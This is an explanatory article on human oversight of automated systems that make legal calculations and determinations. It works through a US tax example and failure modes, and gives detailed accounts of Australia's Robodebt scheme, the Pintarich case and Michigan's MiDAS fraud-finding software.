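# Human oversight of AI and software that make legal calculations and determinations

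## What legal calculations are and how people can supervise them

Governments, courts and firms use computers to work out how much tax people owe, what benefits they can draw, how much debt they must repay and what day they leave prison. Some of this work is legal calculation, which means applying fixed legal rules to facts to get a number or a date. Legal determination means deciding a person's legal position, which may require judgment as well as calculation. Many of these systems are ordinary software without machine learning, though researchers now also test language models on tax returns and on cases that courts have already decided.

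The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene if necessary. Arguments about legal software mostly concern how much oversight it needs, whether courts and the public accept its answers as they would a person's, and who is responsible for its errors.

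### A tax bill in four steps

A divorced American parent has one child and earns $60,000 in wages in 2026, with no other income. Calculating her federal income tax before credits takes four steps.

1. Collect the facts. Her wages are in her employer's records. Where the child slept and who paid the rent are not, so somebody has to ask.
2. Classify the facts under the law. The parent files either as "single" or as "head of household", a status with lower tax. The US Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, sets tests for a divorced parent. She must be unmarried, or count as unmarried, on the last day of the year. She must have paid more than half the cost of keeping up a home that was also the child's main home for more than half the year. The child must also be her "qualifying child" for certain purposes, but she can pass even if her ex-spouse is the one entitled to claim the child as a dependent.
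3. Apply the rule. Subtract the standard deduction (a flat amount free of tax) and run the remainder through the tax brackets.
4. Give effect to the result. An agency sends a bill, pays a refund or starts collecting.

A head of household with $60,000 of income has a 2026 standard deduction of $24,150 (IRS, 2025), which leaves $35,850 to tax. Under the rate tables in *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (IRS, 2025), she pays 10% on the first $17,700 and 12% on the other $18,150, or $1,770 + $2,178 = $3,948. If she files as single, the deduction falls to $16,100 and the 10% bracket stops at $12,400, so she pays $1,240 + $3,780 = $5,020.

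The two bills differ by $1,072, but neither contains an arithmetic mistake, so a checker who re-added every figure on the wrong bill would approve it. A wrong fact at the first step has the same effect, such as a file showing the child at her home for five months instead of seven. The last step can also fail, for example if the agency computes $3,948 correctly but mails the bill to an old address and she misses the deadline to object.

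The example also shows that a single task can involve both calculation and determination. Applying the brackets requires no judgment, but someone may have to decide what counts as a cost of keeping up a home. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, separates decisions on objective criteria from decisions that involve judgment. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), the examples of judgment include whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. Software that applies preset criteria to questions like these may deny people the individual consideration they are legally entitled to. Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that handles complaints about Australia's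 federal agencies, therefore advises agencies to get outside legal advice before automating discretions.

### How different systems go wrong

In a rule-based system, people write the legal rules as explicit instructions. Translating a legal text into code or logic that a computer can execute is called formalization, and the typical errors arise at this step. A programmer may misread a section, or the legislature may amend it without the code being updated. A term can also mean something different in the data than in the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman singles out "spouse" and "income" as terms that agencies must define consistently when one computer system feeds another. Software that receives the wrong quantity under the right name will process it as if it were the right one. Since the code treats identical facts identically, one mistake affects everyone in the same position, possibly thousands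 of people before anyone complains. However, a programmer can usually trace such a mistake to a particular line and fix it for all of them.

Statistical scores use patterns in past cases to estimate things such as the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. A score can work as intended and still be wrong about a particular defendant. It can also be hard to explain. Coglianese (2023) points out in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that machine-learning algorithms find their own patterns in data and do not usually tie a result to particular variables. Tatiana Cutts, in another chapter of the same book, traces bad predictions to two sources. The algorithm may rely on a poor substitute for what matters, such as arrest records in place of crime, or its data may come from people unlike those it is used on. For example, most of the studies behind the dosing algorithms for warfarin,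 a blood thinner, drew on groups more than 95% white European in ancestry, and the algorithms give black patients doses that are too low. Finding that fault requires comparing predictions with outcomes for many people, group by group, because a single patient's file would not reveal it.

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces answers in words, figures or code, and it can give a wrong answer fluently. Asked for the parent's tax, it might use the 2025 standard deduction of $23,625 with the 2026 brackets and get $4,011, which is only $63 too high and may come with a tidy explanation. It might also misread the custody arrangement or cite a rule that does not exist. Rewording the question slightly can change the answer, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Developers can have the model read the documents and pass the figures to a rule-based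 calculator. The calculator then handles the arithmetic, but the model can still get the classification wrong.

These differences are a good reason to ask what kind of system an agency uses before debating its safeguards. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner recommends that agencies publish what kind of system they use, for everything "from simple calculators to machine learning".

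### Where a person can check

Supervision can start before the system makes any decisions, when lawyers and policy staff approve the encoded rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants each rule to cite the section it came from, and the code to follow the structure of the statute, so that a reader can compare the two. The code may still implement the rules wrongly or combine them badly, so policy staff should also help work through test cases, and the agency should test again after every modification. The agency should also keep old versions of the rules, since a decision about last year may need last year's law. For rule-based software, this is probably the easiest stage at which to catch an error, and one correction protects everyone who comes later. A statistical score or a language model may have no list of rules to approve, and the equivalent check is a trial on cases with known answers.

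The next check is on the inputs. An official can compare records from two sources, and the person concerned can dispute data that came from a third party. Someone should also check the questions on the form, because a parent who sees only the boxes "married" and "single" won't report the facts that make her a head of household.

An agency can also have a person approve each result before it takes effect. The EDPS regards supervision at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent harm. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it gives four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to evaluate the decision, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. For a tax bill, enough information means the facts, the filing status and the steps of the calculation, because a reviewer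 can check almost nothing from the total alone.

Auditing a sample of decisions takes less work than reviewing all of them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favorable and unfavorable outcomes. Sampling catches systematic errors more reliably than isolated ones. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets ten wrong for unrelated reasons, a random 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the ten. If a coding fault spoils 500 decisions, around 50 of them will be in the sample, and an attentive auditor should see the pattern. The checklist also proposes occasionally planting false anomalies to measure whether reviewers are attentive.

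The last check is an appeal, which brings in the one person who knows where the child slept. But she has to notice the mistake and have the energy to fight it, and people rarely appeal against errors in their favor. She also needs reasons she can follow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepts that a decision letter may leave out a complex formula, as long as the full calculation stays on record and she can ask for it. When one appeal exposes a fault that affected thousands of others, correcting only her bill is inadequate, and the guide tells agencies to plan for mass correction before they switch the system on.

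### Approving and intervening

Human review means that a person checks the system's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. The effect of review depends largely on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If she must approve each result, nothing goes out until she acts, so cases are delayed when she falls behind. If she may only intervene, results take effect unless she stops them, and a backlog means that unchecked results go out, perhaps without anyone noticing. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) uses two related terms. Humans are "in the loop" when the system only points to options and a person decides, and "out of the loop" when the output fully replaces human judgment.

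Required approval can become a formality, even though it looks like the stronger safeguard. An officer who must approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, also makes cursory approval more likely. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors, but Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people often review algorithmic output badly.

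For this reason, some legal rules test whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, not just whether someone signed it. Under the British test, as the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, a decision about a person is solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), revised its draft guidance on this test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to another law firm, Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a reviewer who has real authority, understands the basis of the output, and can challenge or override it. If an officer approved every output without reading it, the decisions would still be solely automated.

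Cutts doubts that reviewing predictions one at a time can work, even with a diligent reviewer. She argues that officials should resist overriding a tool that predicts better than people do and distributes its errors at least as fairly. If the tool predicts worse, they should not be using it, and case-by-case discretion will not fix it. Part of her evidence is a 1943 study by Sarbin of 162 college freshmen, in which a two-variable formula predicted grades slightly better than counselors who had interviews and many more test scores.

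This argument is stronger against scores than against tax bills. A reviewer who learns that the child spent seven months at the parent's home, not five, is correcting an input to a calculation that has a right answer, while one who overrides a risk score usually has only another guess to replace it with. But Cutts's main recommendation, to test the tool before anyone relies on it, applies to both. The EDPS similarly says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into use until its makers have dealt with the cause.

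Human officials are also fallible. Coglianese and Lai note that decisions on US disability benefits vary markedly between officials, and that correcting one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large staff. Solove and Matsumi reply that machines decide differently from people, and that easily counted facts crowd out other facts. Coglianese and Lai seem to have the stronger argument for calculations under fixed rules, where the same facts are supposed to give the same answer. Solove and Matsumi's argument is stronger the more a decision depends on judgment.

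### Who builds, who decides, who relies

The developer is the person or firm that builds the system. The deployer is the agency, court or firm that uses it to make decisions about other people. The user, such as a caseworker or a taxpayer, operates the system or relies on its output. If the parent prepares her return with commercial software, the software company is the developer and she is the user. The tax agency becomes a deployer when it runs her return through its own system.

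People in these positions accept algorithms on different grounds. Coglianese uses a thermometer to explain what American courts would expect. An official who fines a food company for storing perishables too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but isn't expected to explain how it works. He thinks agencies can justify algorithms in much the same way, by explaining in general terms how they operate and showing that someone has validated them. He also worries that people will miss the chance to speak to a person and have their predicament acknowledged, which a validation study can't provide.

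Responsibility is harder to assign when more people contribute to a result. Suppose the parent overpays $1,072 because the question about her household was badly worded. She gave the answer, the developer wrote the question, and an agency may have accepted the return without reviewing it. For systems run by Australian agencies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman holds that people must answer the questions correctly, but that the agency must give them enough guidance to do so. It also holds that an agency keeps its duties when it hires an outside firm to build the software. The OPC adds that a law authorizing automated decisions must identify, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible. The law then usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own.

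Such a clause establishes whose decision it was, but not who compensates the parent or whether the developer owes her anything. Other countries have settled less. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Law Commission of England and Wales sees no specific legal framework for automated decision-making and is examining whether public bodies need new legislation. The New Zealand Law Commission announced a similar review in April 2026, noting in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* that the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how its agencies should use such systems.

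## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software was a rule-based system without machine learning, and its most important calculation was a simple division. The government used it to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and later admitted that those debts had no proper legal basis.

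### How the scheme raised a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on how much the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their fortnightly income to Centrelink, the program through which the Department of Human Services paid benefits, and Centrelink set each payment accordingly. The tax office also held income figures, but those came from employers and covered a whole financial year, or the part of it the person had worked.

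In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment on a class action over the scheme, Justice Murphy (2021) describes how the system used the two sets of records. It took a person's income from the tax record, divided it evenly among the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. The lawyers on both sides called this income averaging. When the averaged figures indicated an overpayment, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight, recalculated their benefit and sent them a debt notice. The government could then take the money from their tax refund or bank account and add a penalty. Murphy does not mention any official examining the file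 before the notice went out.

The letter shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. The government could open a case with only a mismatch between two databases, but the recipient needed payslips, bank statements or a statement from a former employer to close it, sometimes for work she had done years earlier. Murphy notes that people often had substantial difficulty getting these documents. Someone who had reported all her income correctly could end up with a debt because she had thrown away her payslips.

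### A correct sum with a false premise

Suppose a single man without children earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year. He then loses his job and receives Newstart Allowance, an unemployment benefit, for the other 13. He truthfully reports no income while on the benefit. If his tax record shows the job as lasting all year, averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight. The table uses the late 2016 rates and income test from Services Australia, the department's successor, and leaves out small supplements and credits.

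| Per fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000.00 |
| Full Newstart rate | A$528.70 | A$528.70 |
| Reduction of 50 cents per dollar from A$104 to A$254 | A$0 | A$75.00 |
| Reduction of 60 cents per dollar above A$254 | A$0 | A$447.60 |
| Benefit due | A$528.70 | A$6.10 |

He received A$6,873.10 over 13 fortnights. Based on the averaged figures, he was entitled to only A$79.30, so the system would claim the A$6,793.80 difference, although he owed nothing.

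The right-hand column uses the official thresholds and its arithmetic is correct, but the income in the first line is wrong. His benefit for a fortnight depends on what he earned in that fortnight, which was nothing, and the A$1,000 is his average over the year. A checker could re-add every figure and still approve the result, as with the tax return under the wrong filing status.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and the court allowed for this in the class action. It declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data and the government had no other evidence that the person's pay was steady. But many people who need benefits do casual, part-time or intermittent work, and Murphy thought senior officials and the responsible minister should have seen the problem. The outcome also depended on the dates in the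 tax record. If the employer had recorded that the job ended after 13 fortnights, there would have been no reason for the software to spread the wages over the rest of the year.

### Deanna Amato's debt and the officers who checked it

Deanna Amato worked for a café company and in 2012 began receiving Austudy, a benefit for full-time students aged 25 or older. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records what happened next, as agreed by her lawyers and the government's. Her tax record showed earnings of A$24,811 between 1 July 2011 and 30 June 2012. The department divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. It concluded that she had to repay A$2,924.28 for March to June 2012, plus a penalty of A$291.10. Her two Austudy payments for those months totalled A$2,882.20, so even before the penalty the government was claiming back more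 than it had paid her for those months.

From February 2017, the department assigned a compliance officer to cases in which the recipient had not answered the first letter. The officer applied the average, searched the department's records for an explanation for the difference, and tried twice to phone the recipient. If that produced nothing, the officer was instructed to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to conclude that a debt existed. The officer could not use the income the recipient had originally reported unless it was verified in conversation, even though those reports might be the only fortnightly figures on file. An official therefore reviewed each of these cases, but the instructions ruled out the most likely correction.

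Amato never saw the letters, which went to an address she had left in 2014. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to tell the department she had moved. An officer phoned on two consecutive mornings in February 2018 and left messages. Fifty-three minutes after the second call, an officer decided to apply the average. In September the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, and she learned of the debt from her accountant the following January.

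When she phoned the department, another officer carried out a quality check and found that the calculation wrongly started two weeks before her payments did. The officer cut the debt to A$2,504.42 but kept the averaging method, which was the problem. The officer had checked only whether colleagues followed the method, which is a fairly typical limit of review inside an agency.

Amato sued in June 2019. The next month the department used its legal powers to demand records from her employer and bank, and received both within two weeks. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 across two others. It waived the A$1.48 and returned her money. The agreed chronology contains no earlier request for those records, so the department apparently spent almost two years asking Amato for evidence that it could have collected itself.

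### Tribunal rulings, refunds and the first settlement

In November 2019 Australia's federal government consented to a court declaration that its demand to Amato was invalid. The declaration stated that the information before the decision-maker could not show that she owed the debt.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed officials' decisions, had already rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the Commonwealth kept using averaging to calculate other people's debts. It also did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. Murphy thought that either stopping averaging or appealing could have avoided the hardship that followed.

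Katherine Prygodicz and others started the class action eight days before the Commonwealth conceded Amato's case. The government had by then recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund all of it and reduced the unpaid averaged debts to zero. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized for the scheme that June, according to the *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

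The parties settled the class action for A$112 million including legal costs, and Murphy approved the deal in June 2021. The refunds covered the debts, so the settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. Murphy considered it a very favorable result. The applicants had also sued for negligence and sought damages for distress, but Murphy doubted they could show that the government owed them a duty of care. Without that duty, people whose main loss was months of anxiety would have received little.

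About 202,000 of the 648,000 class members received nothing. Most of their debts were based on payslips and bank statements they had sent in after getting a letter, and Murphy expected their claims to fail. Record matching therefore seems to have uncovered some real overpayments, while averaging made other debts unlawful.

Neither case produced a contested ruling on averaging, since the Commonwealth gave up the point in both.

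### What officials and ministers knew

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely. Much more evidence emerged through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, which made thousands of documents public, including many that the class action's lawyers had never seen. The commission delivered its report in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

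Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, reproduces much of the commission's account of how the scheme was adopted. The Department of Human Services proposed it in 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser there added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

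In February 2015 the two responsible ministers were warned in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison, then minister for social services, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

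The commission found that Morrison knew the plan still relied on averaging, did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then. Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

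Robodebt weakens the case for relying on lawyers' advance approval of the rules to prevent such failures. Lawyers examined the central rule before the scheme began, and their doubts were correct, but their advice did not get through to the people making the decision. A requirement to publish the rule with the legal advice on it might have helped, although governments are usually reluctant to publish legal advice.

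### The further settlement

The commission's documents gave class members grounds to reopen the case. In September 2024 two of them, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement so they could claim misfeasance in public office. For this claim, a claimant must prove that officials acted unlawfully, that they knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they knew of or recklessly disregarded the likely harm. The parties reached a deal after mediation in July 2025 and signed it that September. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, described it as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

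Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. On top of the earlier A$112 million, the Commonwealth will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme, and A$13.5 million in legal costs. A litigation funder will receive A$35 million of the compensation. With the A$751 million in refunds, the total comes to as much as A$1.41 billion, excluding the government's own legal and administrative costs.

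About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the approval. Those who repaid money toward an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can choose an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognized psychiatric illness, plus uncapped aggravated damages. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness as a result of the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

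People whose debts were calculated from their own payslips again receive nothing. One objected that they had gone through "pain and anguish when they have done nothing wrong," but Beach considered the exclusion fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them.

The misfeasance claim never went to trial. Beach, the judge, thought that individual officials' states of mind would have been hard to prove for 2015 and easier from 2017 on. But he thought that holding the Commonwealth liable for the officials would have been "smooth sailing," because they were employees doing their jobs on a program that ministers had approved. All of these claims were against the government that deployed the system, and none depended on a defect in the software, which did what its designers intended.

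### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

In Robodebt, the government tried to enforce what a computer had produced, whereas the tax office wanted to disown a computer-generated letter that Joseph Pintarich had relied on.

In November 2014 Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described that figure as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. If the letter meant what it appeared to, he had saved about A$317,700.

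The tax office later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, Pintarich argued that the tax office had no power to make this later decision, because it had already used up its discretion to waive the interest by issuing the letter.

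In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, the appeal judges, Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would clear the whole debt. They split two to one on whether the letter was a decision.

Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much, and he was still considering the request. The judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. But they thought such cases would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect its officer's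 conclusion.

Kerr, in dissent, thought a court should ask whether the agency was acting within its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard its actions as a decision. The officer was doing his job, had authority to grant the waiver, and meant to send a letter. If he had dictated the letter, received a wrong version from the typist and signed it unread, nobody would doubt that it counted as a decision, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He also disagreed that such cases would be rare. Agencies were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind each one "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past."

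The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported, so the majority's ruling stands.

Kerr's approach seems better suited to letters that people have to act on, although the majority has a point about the waiver itself. The statute allows the tax office to waive this kind of interest only if it is satisfied that certain circumstances exist, and nobody had considered them. It would be strange for a mistake with a template to give away A$317,700 of public money. But the tax office could have argued more narrowly that there was a decision and that the mistake made it invalid. It chose not to, as Kerr pointed out. That argument would have rightly focused on the legal error, and would not have let an agency escape the effect of a letter by giving evidence about what its officer was privately thinking. The person who receives the letter cannot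 know what the officer was thinking, and here a bank had lent money in reliance on the letter.

The ruling raises the question of whether a fully automated debt notice, which no official has considered, is a decision. It may not be if a decision always needs a human mental process. A recipient might then argue that she owes nothing until someone decides that she does, but the same reasoning could hurt her if a court concludes that it has no decision to review. Moshinsky and Derrington did not settle this, offering their two elements as a general description that might not fit every issue. They also found limited help in the case law on which decisions courts can review. Amato's case did not test the point, because an officer had adopted the averaged figure.

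Parliament can avoid the difficulty with a clause that treats a computer's decision as that of an official or agency. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an early example. Such a clause would probably not have helped Pintarich, whose letter came from an officer using a template, not a program with statutory authority to decide. It would not have made Robodebt lawful either, because the official treated as the decision-maker would still have been claiming debts based on averaged income when the law required the income of each fortnight.

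## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the claims against its software suppliers

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people who had drawn unemployment benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS averaged wages much as Robodebt did in Australia, but it also issued findings that people had lied and charged penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment. Some of the people accused sued both the state and the private firms that had helped plan and build the system.

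MiDAS was a rule-based system. Judge David Lawson, who heard the main federal lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. The system ran on "logic trees," branching if-then rules that the agency supplied and a contractor coded.

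### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

A case usually began when a former employer objected to the claim, for example by reporting that the worker had quit, or when MiDAS found a discrepancy between a worker's benefits and wages. The wage records covered a whole quarter, and the software averaged the wages over its 13 weeks. Pay from a new job in March could therefore make benefits drawn in January look improper, as the dissenting judge explains in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. MiDAS ran this comparison on records going back six years.

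The software then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud." It asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Answering "no" to the first question made practically no difference, because the result depended on the answer to the second, which was multiple choice.

| Reason chosen | Automatic result |
|---|---|
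| Needed the money | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid when reporting | Repayment for a mistake |
| Reported net pay instead of gross | Repayment for a mistake |
| Did not understand how to report | Repayment for a mistake |
| Thought the employer reported the earnings | Repayment for a mistake |
| Someone else reported for the claimant | Fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim | Fraud |
| Other | Case leaves the automated process |
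| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

Most of these reasons explain why someone misreported her income, which was not the question on the form. A person who had reported everything correctly could accurately choose only "Other." If she took the question literally and answered that she needed the money, the software recorded fraud. It also ignored any written explanation unless she had chosen "Other."

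Most of the automated fraud findings involved people who did not reply, according to a US Department of Labor investigation that the dissent cites. People had 10 days to answer, or 14 if they corresponded on paper. Many had stopped drawing benefits months or years earlier and had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow up on them. State auditors later found that it had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the phone number on its fraud notices.

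Fraud requires intent, so deciding whether someone committed it is a legal determination that calls for judgment. The district court noted that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether a person had meant to mislead the agency. Its rules treated failing to answer the agency's questionnaire, or ticking the wrong box on it, as proof of intent.

A person had 30 days to appeal a finding. If she did not, the software issued a demand for repayment, a penalty and interest, and could then intercept her tax refunds. Wage garnishment came next. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer reported that she had quit, and she did not answer the questionnaire. The agency demanded repayment of $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty, or $35,475 in total. At 1% a month, interest would add about $355 in the first month. Cahoo discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy, though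 she admitted deleting emails from the agency and leaving its letters unread in her online account.

### What the staff did

Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but they used the same logic trees as the software when they made the fraud decision. An examiner opened Cahoo's fraud case in May 2014, and the fraud finding came a year later because she had not replied. A case could therefore involve an employee without anyone assessing whether the accused person had lied.

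The files do not always make clear whether a person or the software decided. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. But the word "batch," which marked automated steps, appeared beside each status change in her case, and the changes happened seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Staff were more involved in Hyon Pak's case. He had received an older questionnaire that explicitly accused him of fraud and explained why, and he had replied in writing. Employees entered his answers, opened the investigation and made the decision using evidence from both sides. Lawson therefore dismissed Pak's claim in the March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

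The agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after employees told its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, and she replied that the agency could find no federal rule against it. In November, the department formally concluded that the practice broke federal law. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

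### How many findings the state reversed

An early review found that 93% of the automated fraud findings it covered were wrong. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the agency had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

In August 2017, the agency finished a broader review of 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. According to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%. It overturned 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases the software had referred to an investigator.

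The investigators' lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, although they may have received different kinds of cases. But 44% is still a terrible rate for findings that a person had handled. Part of the explanation is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of the cases that staff had worked on and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged quarterly wages. An investigator who starts with a false weekly income from that averaging can easily reach the same false conclusion as the software.

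These percentages measure wrongful accusations of fraud, and some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid. Because the agency was reviewing its own decisions, its high reversal rates are more credible than low ones would have been.

### Bauserman and the claim against the state

Grant Bauserman received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency notified him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910. He objected in time through its website. The agency sent his objection to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, before anyone had decided the dispute, the agency took his tax refund. It withdrew the findings that September and returned his money.

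Bauserman and two others sued the agency for violating the due process clause of Michigan's constitution, which forbids the state to take property without fair procedures. The agency replied that the unemployment statute already let them appeal. A majority of the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can seek damages from the state for constitutional violations unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The majority found an appeal about benefits inadequate because the plaintiffs sought compensation for how the agency had taken their property.

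The vote was 4–3. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages and that the majority had given courts too much discretion to decide when a remedy is adequate. His point about the separation of powers was reasonable, but his approach would have left someone like Bauserman with little more than the return of his own money.

Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers could sue. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any deductions. A strict deadline may explain some of the gap between the number who could sue and the number covered. The Michigan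 Supreme Court had ruled earlier in the case that people had six months to act after the state first took their property, which allowed Bauserman's claim but barred that of another plaintiff, Karl Williams.

The 2022 decision concerned only whether the plaintiffs could seek damages if they proved their allegations. Because the parties settled, the state paid without a trial on whether MiDAS had violated Michigan's constitution.

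### Cahoo and the claims against officials

Cahoo and four others sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court in March 2017. They relied mainly on Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue those who use state authority to violate their constitutional rights. They asked to represent everyone in their position, but Lawson refused in 2020, partly because the court would have had to determine whether each person had received notice. Cahoo, Mendyk and the others could continue only with their own claims.

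The officials relied on qualified immunity, which protects government employees from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. This defense initially failed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), where the Sixth Circuit had to assume that the allegations were true, including that the agency cut off benefits and seized money without prior notice or a hearing. Earlier cases had clearly prohibited this.

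By 2023 four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence had changed their claim. All four had stopped drawing benefits before the agency accused them, and the agency had issued notices and allowed 30 days for an appeal before it took any money. The Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 that no earlier case clearly prohibited this procedure, so Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, who had headed the agency's policy group, were immune. The majority did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. It agreed that software should not make findings about intent, but said it would have ruled the same way if employees had run the whole process.

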